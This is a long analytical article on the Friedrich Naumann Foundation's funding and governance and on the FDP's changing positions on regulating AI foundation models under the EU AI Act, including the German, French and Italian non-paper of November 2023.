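# The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, the FDP and the regulation of AI foundation models

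## The foundation, the party and the AI Act

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom is a German political foundation close to the Free Democratic Party (FDP), a liberal, pro-business party. It runs political education courses, awards scholarships, keeps offices abroad and publishes policy papers, mostly with public money. The FDP was part of Germany's federal government from December 2021 to November 2024, during which the European Union negotiated the AI Act, the world's first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. One of the last disputes was over foundation models, the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. In November 2023 Germany joined France and Italy in proposing codes of conduct for these models instead of binding duties. The foundation was publishing on AI in the same period.

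### Party-affiliated foundations in German law

Six German parties each have a foundation that shares their outlook and receives federal money. For decades the Bundestag, the federal parliament, granted this money through the annual budget without a dedicated statute. The Federal Constitutional Court's ruling of 22 February 2023 made a statute necessary. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2023) records that the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats, the Greens and the FDP introduced a joint bill for the federal foundations, which became law in December 2023. The ruling later prompted a state bill too, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Finanzierung politischer Stiftungen in Baden-Württemberg* (2024).

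Under the resulting funding act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Finanzierung politischer Stiftungen aus dem Bundeshaushalt* (2023), a foundation qualifies only if a party recognises it by mutual agreement, and a party can recognise only one. This fits slightly awkwardly with the act's requirement that the foundation be independent of that party in law and in fact, act on its own responsibility and keep a proper distance. A paper from the Naumann Foundation is therefore not an FDP position, and the party has no legal power to dictate what the foundation publishes.

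Under the funding act, foundations may choose their legal form. The act lists the other five as registered associations ("e. V.") but the Naumann Foundation without that suffix, which suggests that it is a foundation in the strict legal sense. A government table from 2025, however, adds "e. V." to its name. The act is probably more reliable, but the legal form does not affect the funding rules.

Those rules tie the money to elections in two ways. First, a foundation becomes eligible once its party has entered the Bundestag as a parliamentary group for at least the third term in a row. Once a foundation has received funding for two consecutive terms, its grants continue even if its party misses one term. Second, the government divides the money according to the parties' average results over the last four federal elections. Each election counts from the following budget year.

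In 2024, the six foundations shared €148 million from the general grant for civic education. Each received a base of 1 per cent, or €1.48 million, and the remaining €139.12 million was divided according to the key. The Naumann Foundation's share under the key was 12.0 per cent, about €16.69 million, so it received €18.17 million in total.

### The foundation's money after the 2025 election

The Naumann Foundation received about €77.4 million in 2024 from the five main budget lines for political foundations, up from €73.4 million in 2021. These totals are sums of the payments listed in the Bundestag's *Finanzierung der parteinahen Stiftungen im Jahr 2024* (2025), a government answer to questions from the far-right party AfD. More than half, €39.7 million, came from the development ministry's budget. The rest was the civic education grant, €9.3 million for scholarships, €8.9 million from the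 Foreign Office and €1.2 million for investment. Smaller grants, most of them also open to other applicants, brought in another €3.9 million.

In February 2025 the FDP won 4.3 per cent of the vote, short of the 5 per cent it needed to enter the Bundestag. The foundation remained eligible for funding because the law allows one term outside parliament. But its share under the key fell from 12.0 to 8.4 per cent, starting in 2026, partly because the key uses an average of the last four elections, in which the 4.3 per cent replaced the FDP's record 14.6 per cent from 2009.

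The rest of the drop comes from a new claimant, the Desiderius Erasmus Foundation, which is close to the AfD. It would receive 13.2 per cent under the government's calculation, provided that it also passes the funding act's test of commitment to the democratic constitutional order. Without it in the calculation, the Naumann Foundation's share would be about 9.7 per cent, so the FDP's own results explain roughly two thirds of the drop.

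At 2024 spending levels, the lower share would cost the foundation about €23 million a year. The foundation aims to save about €25 million a year from 2026, citing rising staff and infrastructure costs as well as the lower share. The foundation's *From Educational Organization to Campaign Platform* announced the closure of its main training centre, the Theodor Heuss Academy in Gummersbach, at the end of 2025, along with several offices abroad. Under the new strategy, the foundation wants to put its remaining money into political training and campaigns, and to judge its international work more by its effect in Germany.

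If the FDP also fails to enter the next Bundestag, the government must stop the foundation's grants by the end of that budget year and can then provide at most one more year of money to wind it up. The foundation would qualify again only after the party had entered parliament at three consecutive elections.

### Who runs the foundation

According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, its board of trustees elects five unpaid directors for four-year terms, and the directors appoint the chief executive. The trustees themselves serve six-year terms. The foundation's February 2025 organisation chart lists Karl-Heinz Paqué as chairman and Annett Witte as chief executive (Friedrich Naumann Foundation, 2025). Paqué, an economics professor in Magdeburg, has headed the board since 2018. He sat in the state parliament of Saxony-Anhalt for the FDP from 2002 to 2008 (Friedrich Naumann Foundation, *Karl-Heinz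 Paqué*). His predecessor was Wolfgang Gerhardt, a former FDP leader, whose death the foundation marked in its annual report for 2024 (Friedrich Naumann Foundation, 2025).

Four of the five directors hold or have held office for the FDP. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Bodies*, a list from the months after the governing coalition broke up, has these names beside Paqué's:

- Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, deputy chairwoman, a former federal justice minister;
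- Maren Jasper-Winter, a member of the FDP group in Berlin's state parliament;
- Florian Rentsch, treasurer, a former state minister in Hesse who now chairs a banking association;
- Anne Brasseur, a former education minister of Luxembourg and the only director from outside the FDP.

The trustees had even closer ties to the government of 2021 to 2024. They included Christian Lindner, who was party leader at the time and finance minister until November 2024, and Bettina Stark-Watzinger, the former research minister. Two former state secretaries, the officials just below a minister, from the same two ministries were also trustees. One of them, Steffen Saebisch, had earlier been the foundation's managing director. Other trustees came from business, including a manager of the electrical and digital industry association ZVEI and a head of public policy at Airbnb. Neither Volker Wissing nor Marco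 Buschmann, the FDP ministers with the most direct interest in the AI Act, was listed. Such overlaps make it easy for the foundation and the party to exchange ideas, but they are not evidence that any particular idea passed between them.

### The FDP in government

The FDP governed as the smallest partner in a coalition with Chancellor Olaf Scholz's Social Democrats and the Greens. Three ministries had a stake in AI regulation. Wissing ran the ministry for digital affairs and transport, and Buschmann ran the justice ministry. The Green vice-chancellor, Robert Habeck, ran the economy ministry, which was responsible for industry and start-ups. The coalition ended in November 2024, when Scholz dismissed Lindner. Wissing then left the FDP but stayed in office.

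Accounts differ on which ministries led for Germany on the AI Act. Habeck's and Buschmann's ministries most likely led jointly, while Wissing's ministry took part and Wissing himself was prominent in public. If so, a Green and an FDP minister shared the lead, and both had to agree to any German position on foundation models.

Each coalition partner gained leverage from how Germany votes in the Council, where the member states' governments decide on EU laws. Germany has a single vote, and its coalitions customarily abstain when the partners cannot agree. Most EU laws need a qualified majority, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The FDP could therefore keep Germany from voting for a text the party disliked, but it could not set the German position alone.

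### Risk classes and foundation models

The EU began with non-binding rules. A group of experts wrote ethics guidelines for the Commission in 2019, and the Commission published a white paper with options for legislation in February 2020. The AI Act is modelled on EU product law. According to the Bundestag's *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), an overview by parliament's European affairs department, the Act is meant to improve the single market and support innovation while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Its duties grow with the risk a system poses.

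| Risk class | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring of citizens | Ban |
| High | Software that screens job applicants | Duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters | No specific duties under these classes |

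These classes mostly depend on what a system is for, but a foundation model has no single purpose. The same model can draft advertisements, sort job applications or answer medical questions. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, quote the Council's working definition of a foundation model as a large model able "to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". They distinguish it from a general-purpose AI system, a product that adds ordinary software and a user interface to such a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on foundation models such as GPT-4. The final Act uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model for roughly what the debate of 2023 called a foundation model.

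Lawmakers had to decide whether to place duties only on AI applications or also on the underlying models, and nearly every position in the later dispute was an answer to this problem. If only the application is regulated, a company that builds a recruitment tool has to answer for a model it did not train and may be unable to inspect. Extending the duties to the model means its developer has to guard against uses it may never learn about, even when most customers use the model for harmless things.

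### How the Act came about

The Council and the European Parliament each adopt their own version of a Commission proposal. Negotiators from the three institutions then look for a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues. Parliament and Council must still approve the result formally. The AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force:

- **21 April 2021.** The Commission published its proposal, which had no rules for foundation models. Later that year Slovenia, then chairing the Council, drafted an Article 52a that left general-purpose AI outside the Act unless someone sold or used it for an application that the Act covered.
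- **6 December 2022.** The Council adopted its position, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. France, in the chair earlier that year, had proposed some duties for general-purpose AI that might serve high-risk uses. Its Czech successors went further and proposed the full set of high-risk duties. The adopted text left it to the Commission to specify later how these would apply.
- **14 June 2023.** Parliament adopted its position, including an Article 28b with duties for every foundation model.
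- **24 October 2023.** A trilogue moved towards a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Parliament thereby gave up its demand for the same rules for all. The German, French and Italian paper followed in November.
- **8 December 2023.** The negotiators reached political agreement. Binding duties for GPAI models stayed in the text.
- **1 August 2024.** The Act entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its rules apply in stages, and those for GPAI models began to apply in August 2025.

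### Parliament's Article 28b

Article 28b was the strictest version of model regulation that any of the three institutions adopted. Developers would have had to meet its requirements before placing a foundation model on the EU market, whatever the risk class of its later applications. It made no exception for small developers or models under an open-source licence.

The developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to document the risks that remained. It had to govern training data properly, which included checking for bias and whether the sources were suitable. It also had to ensure appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and to test for them, for example with the help of independent experts. Other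 duties covered energy use, quality management and registration in an EU database. The developer also had to give companies building on the model technical documentation and usable instructions, so that they could meet their own obligations.

Three more duties applied to models that generate text, images or other content. Users had to be told they were dealing with an AI system, and the developer had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

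Many of these duties resembled those for high-risk systems, but they would have applied to the model itself. A company such as Aleph Alpha, the German developer that hoped to compete with OpenAI, would have had to start meeting them before any customer had decided how to use its model.

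## What the FDP wanted, from limited duties to an exemption for models

In January 2023, five months before the European Parliament adopted Article 28b, the FDP's members of the Bundestag accepted binding requirements for developers of general-purpose AI. By February 2025 their chairman, Christian Dürr, wanted foundation models exempt from the AI Act in principle. In the two years between, FDP ministers called the Act an important success, criticised it and defended it as better than no law at all.

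### The group's paper of January 2023

A few weeks after ChatGPT's release, the FDP's parliamentary group, the FDP-Bundestagsfraktion (2023), published six recommendations for the negotiations between Council and Parliament. The group welcomed a uniform European law on AI, which it expected to give developers and users legal certainty and to make AI easier to trust. It worried about slow uptake in Germany, citing a 2022 survey by the digital industry association Bitkom in which only 5 per cent of companies with fewer than 100 employees used AI.

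The sixth recommendation concerned general-purpose AI systems. The group's examples were systems that recognise images or speech, answer questions or translate texts, so the category was wider than foundation models but included products like ChatGPT. The group argued that developers cannot foresee every use of such a system while programming it, and therefore supported a limited set of duties. The original provider would have to meet "realistically achievable" requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and share information about them with the companies that might put the system on the market.

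The group asked providers of general-purpose AI to meet only one article of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, the one on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It left out the other rules, such as those on risk management and human oversight, and proposed nothing like the duties on energy use, registration and copyright that Parliament later wrote into Article 28b. Still, the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements would have applied to developers however their customers used the system, so the proposal would have regulated the technology itself, though lightly.

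The group also wanted the law to divide responsibilities more clearly along the value chain. It argued that developers of free and open-source AI should be liable only for their own part, not for the obligations of whoever markets the system.

Most of the other recommendations were meant to lighten the load on companies:

- The definition of AI should move closer to that of the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies, and cover only machine learning and knowledge-based approaches. Ordinary software would stay outside the Act.
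- Companies should assess most high-risk systems themselves against clear lists of requirements, because outside testing bodies would add cost and delay.
- The Commission should be able to take a system out of the high-risk class if it turned out not to endanger fundamental rights. It should also publish practical guides for start-ups, few of which have a legal department.
- In regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under an authority's supervision, there should be room to apply data protection law and even the AI Act itself more flexibly.

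### Lenient with developers, strict with the state

In one recommendation, the group favoured stricter rules. The coalition agreement of 2021 had promised to use European law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces and automated scoring by the state. The group reminded the government of this promise and urged it to press for both bans more clearly. It described the AI Act as a protective wall for civil rights and demanded a right to anonymity in public spaces and online.

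Both halves of the paper follow from the same liberal premise that people may do as they like, and whoever wants to restrict them must give a good reason. A start-up that releases a translation system restricts nobody, so the state should have to point to a concrete risk before it imposes duties. A state that identifies everyone who walks through a railway station interferes with people who have done nothing wrong and cannot opt out, so it should have to justify doing so. The group did not spell out this reasoning, but the paper's title, roughly "open to technology and compatible with fundamental rights", combines the two demands.

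The premise is weaker when applied to private power. A job applicant rejected by a company's software cannot opt out either. The group partly allowed for this by accepting extra duties for systems that endanger fundamental rights, but the coalition's promise on scoring concerned only the state. In a 2023 motion, the AfD sought to extend the ban on social scoring to private actors, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023).

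The group objected mainly to new surveillance, and much less to the state's use of algorithms on data it already held. In a second paper, from November 2023, the FDP-Bundestagsfraktion (2023) wanted authorities to use AI against tax and welfare fraud. Software would also check applications for family benefits, at first with a caseworker's approval. Once the system worked almost without errors, that approval would no longer be needed, and citizens who disagreed with a decision could ask an official to review it. For the tax administration, the group demanded a law to ensure control of the algorithms. It noted that in much other law enforcement, collecting the necessary data would mean massive intrusions on freedom.

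### Wissing, Hahn and the November paper

In an April 2023 interview with the newspaper *Bild am Sonntag*, Wissing, the digital minister, said he wanted a European legal framework for AI quickly, before it was too late for sensible regulation (Block and Uhlenbroich, 2023, *WISSING-Interview*). He said the framework should permit AI only if it keeps to European values such as democracy, transparency and neutrality, but that regulation must not go too far. Italy had just acted against ChatGPT over its use of Italian data, and Wissing called a ban completely the wrong approach. He argued that if every European country copied Italy, nobody would develop AI in Europe and people would be left with American and Chinese systems.

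Wissing spoke of the *use* of AI, which fits with regulating applications. But he did not say whether the maker of the model or of the product should be responsible for neutrality, and the interview is too general to place him on either side of the later dispute.

Wissing had limited room for manoeuvre. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a July 2023 motion by Germany's conservative opposition, cites a government answer under which Wissing's ministry was supposed to conduct the negotiations in Brussels, although two other ministries officially led on the Act. The CDU/CSU said Wissing had failed to push for innovation in the Council because the coalition disagreed internally. It was attacking a political opponent, but the government had indeed reserved the right to seek further changes in a statement attached to its approval of the Council position in December 2022.

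A complete exemption for general-purpose AI was under discussion by then. Muller (2023), in *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, told a parliamentary hearing in May that proposals ranged from leaving such systems out of the Act to giving them a separate status. The FDP group's January position fell between the two. In October 2023 Svenja Hahn, an FDP member of the European Parliament who later contributed to a European Liberal Forum study, argued for regulating applications.

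The group's paper of November 2023 described ten fields in which Germany should make more use of AI, from rail timetables and cancer screening to building permits and power grids. It also called for every school and other educational institution to have its own chief technology officer. It did not defend codes of conduct for foundation models or revise the January position, although it appeared in the same month as the joint paper with France and Italy, which Wissing supported.

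Where the group did discuss rules, they were mostly for particular fields. It wanted clear and workable law for AI in health care, for example, and stressed that financial supervisors must be able to give legally sound reasons for decisions involving AI. Internationally, it preferred common G7 rules to acting alone. Its toughest demand was a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. These positions are consistent with regulating applications, but they are not evidence that the group had already given up the duties for original providers that it had supported in January.

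### FDP ministers on the finished Act

The agreement negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding duties for GPAI models, but the FDP's ministers still spoke of it with some pride. In January 2024 the research minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, told a workshop in Brussels that the world's first AI law was an important success for transparency, safety and reliability. She added that Europe's vision for AI must not stop at rulebooks and that research needed freedom from unnecessary constraints. The FDP's *EU in die KI-Spitzenposition bringen* (2024) covers her speech.

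Wissing said something similar in April. In the FDP's *Eine Frage der Souveränität* (2024), he called values-based regulation especially important for Europe. He also warned against depending on California for AI and cited Aleph Alpha as evidence of Germany's strength. Regulation and independence can conflict, because a duty on all model developers binds both OpenAI and Aleph Alpha, the company that is supposed to make Europe less dependent on OpenAI.

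The following month he and his colleagues from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania presented "Make it simple", a strategy paper for the next European Commission. According to the FDP's *Weniger Bürokratie, bessere Verfügbarkeit von Daten* (2024), the four ministers wanted every new EU law to undergo a cost-benefit check for its effect on small and medium-sized companies. They also wanted citizens and businesses to have to give public authorities the same data only once, and asked for more sandboxes and more support for data centres that can train large language models. The party's summary includes no exemption for such models. Wissing said the EU had passed a great many digital laws and should now pause and implement them.

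He kept to this position after the Act entered into force in August 2024. In an interview with the German Press Agency, published in English as Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*, he said he would have liked rules friendlier to innovation, but "a compromise is better than no regulation at all". He said start-ups wanted to develop technology rather than employ lawyers, and that developers would avoid Europe if they could never be sure they were complying with the law. He treated the Act as settled and called for lean oversight by existing authorities.

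### Dürr's exemption

After the coalition fell apart in November 2024, the FDP no longer had a government compromise to defend in the election campaign. Its demands changed little at first. In its election programme, the party promised to make the implementation of the AI Act clearly more innovation-friendly. On 13 January 2025 its federal board criticised the Act more sharply in the *Ergänzende Beschlüsse zum Bundestagswahlprogramm 2025* (2025), saying that in its present form the Act gave Europe no advantage as a place to do business. The board still proposed to remedy this through better national implementation.

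This could do little for foundation models. The Act is an EU regulation that applies directly in every member state, and the Commission enforces the rules for GPAI models. A German government can decide which authorities supervise applications and how helpful they are to start-ups, but it cannot release a model developer from its duties.

Four weeks later Dürr asked for a change to the law itself. He spoke to the press on 10 February, as the AI summit in Paris began and less than two weeks before the election. American investors had announced 500 billion dollars for the Stargate data centre project, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just unsettled the industry with a new model. In the FDP's *Deutschland droht den Anschluss zu verlieren* (2025), Dürr says the Act must go back to the "assembly hall". He wants it to exempt foundation models in principle and cover only finished products, and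 he wants the research and development phase to be free of regulatory requirements.

The demand on research was fairly modest, because the Act already excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Exempting models would have been a much larger change, since it would have removed most or all of the GPAI duties due to apply from August 2025. The demand for this exemption also reversed the group's January 2023 position that the original provider should have to meet requirements and pass information on.

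The reversal may be less complete than it appears. The German word Dürr used, *grundsätzlich*, means "as a rule" as well as "in principle" and leaves room for exceptions, though he named none. A statement to the press, even by the head of the parliamentary group, also does not have the standing of a party programme. The board's resolutions of the previous month contained no exemption for models. In them, the board even asked the state for a reliable legal framework for training AI on copyrighted works, which concerns how models are developed rather than how they are used.

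It is unclear why Dürr went further than the programme. The most likely reasons are the campaign and the news from the United States and China, and he no longer had to agree on a position with the Greens and Social Democrats. He pointed out that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, was also calling for the Act to be revised.

### The case for regulating applications

The argument behind Dürr's demand is scattered over several of these statements. Put together, it runs as follows.

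1. Harm depends on use, so the same model can be harmless in one product and damaging in another.
2. The developer does not know all the uses. This was the group's starting point in January 2023.
3. A duty on the model therefore makes the developer pay for precautions that most customers do not need.
4. Small developers feel these costs most. They have few lawyers, and they are trying to catch up with much larger rivals abroad.
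5. The company that sells a finished product knows what it is for and can test it for that purpose, so the law should hold that company responsible.

Dürr also complained that Europe writes laws before the business models exist, and said the business models should come first. If lawmakers wait, they can see which products cause problems. But people may already have been harmed by then, and companies have to rebuild products they are already selling.

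The first two steps are convincing for harms that depend on context. A developer cannot sensibly certify that a general language model is fit to advise on cancer treatment. The third step is weaker, because some properties of a model carry over to every product built on it. If a model is easy to manipulate with hidden instructions, this is a problem in both a recruitment tool and a bank's chatbot, and the developer can test for it without knowing about either. The fourth step is a good reason to exempt small developers, but it does not explain why OpenAI or Google should also be exempt.

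### Faults that downstream firms cannot repair

The most practical objection to the last step is that the fault may lie in the model itself. Suppose a start-up sells software that ranks job applicants and buys access to another company's language model. The model tends to rate women's CVs lower because of patterns in its training data. Under the AI Act, the start-up is the provider of a high-risk system and has to deal with the bias.

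It can test the model with pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, compare the scores and correct the output. But it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model from scratch, and the supplier's next version may undo the correction. It may face the same problem with another supplier.

In November 2023, the FDP group wrote that AI can never be neutral, because people produce the data that goes into it, and that algorithms reproduce the gaps and biases in that data. It demanded neutral criteria and traceable results for software that matches jobseekers with vacancies. A company that only buys access to a model will struggle to guarantee either.

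In a motion that July, the CDU/CSU had supported documentation duties for the largest model developers because the companies that buy from them must be able to meet their own obligations under the Act.

Under Dürr's exemption, a start-up with ten employees would carry the legal risk for a model it cannot examine, although the FDP had wanted to protect such companies from legal costs. Supporters of an exemption can answer that customers can insist on test results and documentation in their contracts, and that a developer that refuses will lose business to one that provides them. This may well work between two large companies, but a small start-up usually accepts a big supplier's standard terms.

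The group's proposal of January 2023 handles the problem better. Under it, the developer tests accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity once and passes the results on, and each customer then checks its own application. The list did not explicitly include bias, but the downstream company would still have test results it could use. The objection is therefore strong against a full exemption but much weaker against limited duties. It also does not justify all of Article 28b, because registering a model in an EU database or recording its energy use does not help the maker of a recruitment tool.

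Dürr's wording was also imprecise. He spoke of "foundation models like OpenAI", but OpenAI is a company that sells both models and finished products. If the Act covered only finished products, OpenAI would have duties for ChatGPT but none for the same model when another company buys access to it and builds its own product, which is when the start-up most needs OpenAI's help.

### How far the CDU/CSU agreed

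The FDP shared much of its programme with others on the centre-right. The CDU/CSU motion also called for a narrow definition of AI, relief for start-ups and better sandboxes, but the two groups differed unexpectedly on models.

| Issue | FDP-Bundestagsfraktion, January 2023 | CDU/CSU-Fraktion, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Original providers of general-purpose AI | Only very large developers of foundation models, on a list with clear criteria |
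| Content | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity; information for those who market the system | Documentation duties from Article 28b |
| Smaller developers | No general exemption; limited liability for open source | Only the rules for systems that are not high-risk |
| Definition of AI | Machine learning and knowledge-based approaches | Machine learning at the core; logic- and knowledge-based approaches out |
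| Biometric recognition in public | Ban | No demand for a ban |

The CDU/CSU based its proposal on the Digital Services Act, an EU law that places extra duties on very large online platforms. It also wanted to delete the copyright duties for foundation models, arguing that these belonged in copyright law. According to figures it cited, 73 per cent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China, so a rule for the largest developers would have applied mainly to foreign companies. For a small German developer, the CDU/CSU's proposal was arguably more generous than the FDP's.

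The comparison is inexact because the CDU/CSU was responding to a parliamentary text that did not exist in January. But its motion shows that in mid-2023 a party with similar economic views could support binding duties for the biggest models and still call its position friendly to innovation. The motion was close to the tiered approach that the trilogue took up in October.

When the Bundestag debated the motion that month, the FDP opposed it. Michael Theurer, an FDP state secretary in Wissing's ministry, defended the Act's risk-based approach, as did Franziska Brantner of the Greens. According to the Bundestag, he wanted a framework for trustworthy AI in which the law could also punish abuses. His party colleague Maximilian Funke-Kaiser accused the conservatives of having missed generative AI altogether when they helped write Germany's earlier AI strategies. Even the AfD included a version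 of the application principle in its own motion, opposing the classification of systems as high-risk without regard to their specific use.

The FDP therefore stood out in 2023 mainly for combining light rules for companies with firm limits on state surveillance. Its position on foundation models became distinctive only later, when Dürr proposed exempting even the very large developers that the CDU/CSU had wanted to regulate.

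## The German, French and Italian paper of November 2023

Fifteen months before Dürr called for an exemption, the German government made a milder proposal in Brussels, in a joint unofficial position paper, or "non-paper", with France and Italy. The paper reached the press on 18 November 2023, in the last weeks of the trilogue.

### Model cards and codes of conduct

In Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the governments started from the principle that the Act regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as such". They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, but opposed "un-tested norms" for the models underneath. For these they wanted "mandatory self-regulation", which would have worked like this:

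1. The developer writes a model card for each foundation model and makes it available. The card explains how the model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. The governments' examples of its contents included the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.
2. Developers also follow codes of conduct, which could draw on the principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process. The codes are meant to secure the flow of information to companies that build on the model and to protect the model against abuse.
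3. An AI governance body could help to write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies can report a developer's breaches to it, and it makes suspected violations public.
4. There are no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly break the transparency requirements during an observation period and do not correct this, a system of sanctions could follow, but only after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment.

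The governments described the model card as the mandatory element but did not say which legal provision would oblige a developer to write one. Article 69 of the draft Act, which they cited as a template, dealt with voluntary codes. Any later sanctions would have covered only breaches of transparency, so a developer that published an honest card for a badly secured model apparently could not have been sanctioned. Introducing them would probably have required another EU law, which could have taken years.

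The three governments also rejected a two-tier approach with additional duties for the most powerful models, even though it would have spared most European developers. Rinke (2023) reported for Reuters in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* that the governments feared customers would trust smaller providers less if the rules bound only the large, mostly American ones.

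### From Rome to the walkout

The initiative began with the economy ministers. On 30 October 2023, Habeck met Adolfo Urso of Italy and Bruno Le Maire of France in Rome, along with industry representatives. In their joint statement, reproduced by the Italian Embassy in Paris in *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, Habeck called for innovation-friendly rules, "including general purpose AI", and said that rules should apply where specific risks arise in application. Habeck, a Green, thus publicly backed the application principle almost three weeks before the joint paper appeared.

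The trilogue broke down between these two events. At a technical meeting on 10 November, several large member states, including France and Germany, asked the negotiators to withdraw the planned approach to foundation models, according to *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives left the room together because Spain, which chaired the Council, had no clear negotiating mandate. *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, dates the setback to a Council working party on 9 November, so the governments may have raised their objections there first. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, later said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that on the day of the walkout he would have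 put the chance of success at "maybe 0% or 10%".

The joint paper therefore hardened the dispute but did not cause the walkout. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) quotes an unnamed Parliament official calling it "a declaration of war". Table.Media reported on 21 November that binding rules for foundation models no longer seemed likely to find a qualified majority in the Council.

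### Who wrote the paper

In the Bundestag's digital committee, the CDU/CSU member Reinhard Brandl asked the government where the paper came from. Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary in Habeck's ministry, answered, "Well, France, Germany and Italy." When Brandl pressed her, she said it had started with the Rome meeting, followed by a joint process within the government. Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a senior official in Buschmann's justice ministry, added that no single ministry had written the paper. The exchange is in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of 13 December.

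On 15 November, Benjamin Brake, an official from Wissing's ministry, told the committee that the economy and justice ministries were in charge of the AI Act, while his ministry handled the G7 talks, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report published by Inquirer Technology, names the economy and digital ministries as joint leads instead. Brake is the better source, since he had no reason to play down his minister's role.

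### The FDP's share

The FDP's strongest claim to credit is for the codes of conduct. Wissing told the committee in December that he had personally proposed such a code to the G7 digital ministers, partly to prepare the negotiations on the AI Act. This is his own account, but it fits with his ministry's responsibility for the G7 talks and the joint paper's reference to the G7 principles. It is unclear what Buschmann's ministry contributed to the wording on foundation models.

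The coalition agreed on the principle of regulating applications of AI. Wissing told Reuters he was very pleased with the agreement and that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" to compete at the top. Habeck's ministry likewise said that laws and state control should cover the application of AI, not AI itself. Brantner spoke more cautiously of a balance between opportunities and risks.

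The partners also agreed on some transparency for models. Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for start-ups, told the committee on 15 November that the government wanted transparency rules to apply to the development of models and the core of the Act to apply to their use. At the same meeting, Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP praised the government's position as the right mix of business sense and civil rights.

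Brantner and Wissing differed in emphasis after the December deal. Brantner said the government had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the Act entirely, and she welcomed the fact that smaller companies would receive information from developers. Wissing spoke to the committee the same afternoon and worried that nobody could foresee the effects of regulating the technology and that developers might leave Europe. The FDP could have blocked a stricter German position, but a Green-led ministry had started the initiative and kept defending it, so the FDP did not have to force it on its coalition partners.

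### Aleph Alpha and Mistral

Germany had approved the Council's position of December 2022, which extended duties to general-purpose AI. This helps explain why Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* described the joint paper as a U-turn. European developers had lobbied the German and French governments in the months before the paper.

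Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Scholz, Habeck and Wissing all attended such meetings. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, was also a guest at the cabinet's retreat in August. In lobby papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only the application of models.

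The French company Mistral was only a few months old and had 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former state secretary for digital affairs who had called for more regulation while in office in 2022. Representatives of Mistral and another start-up, Dust, dined with President Macron at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and, the next week, had seen the state's highest representative make an announcement based on it.

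Aleph Alpha's meetings show that it had access, and the similarity between its demand and the German position makes influence plausible. But the principle of regulating applications predated its campaign: the Commission had built its 2021 proposal on it. On 24 October, Aleph Alpha joined a public statement, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposed detailed documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models. It also proposed external testing before release and independent audits afterwards for developers that kept their models closed. The joint paper, less than four weeks later, demanded less of developers than Aleph Alpha had publicly accepted, so the governments did not simply copy the company's public position.

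A member of the committee confronted the government with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's charge that it was protecting national champions. Christmann hardly denied this, replying that the government wanted the best conditions for companies developing models in Europe.

### Critics and qualified supporters

Most critics doubted that the codes would bind anyone. Open Future, a group that promotes open access to knowledge, called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron in its opinion piece *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, argued in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) that companies would choose the rules they liked. It recalled that the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving a voluntary code on disinformation. Model cards, which Google researchers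 introduced in 2019, were already common and relied on developers' own assessments.

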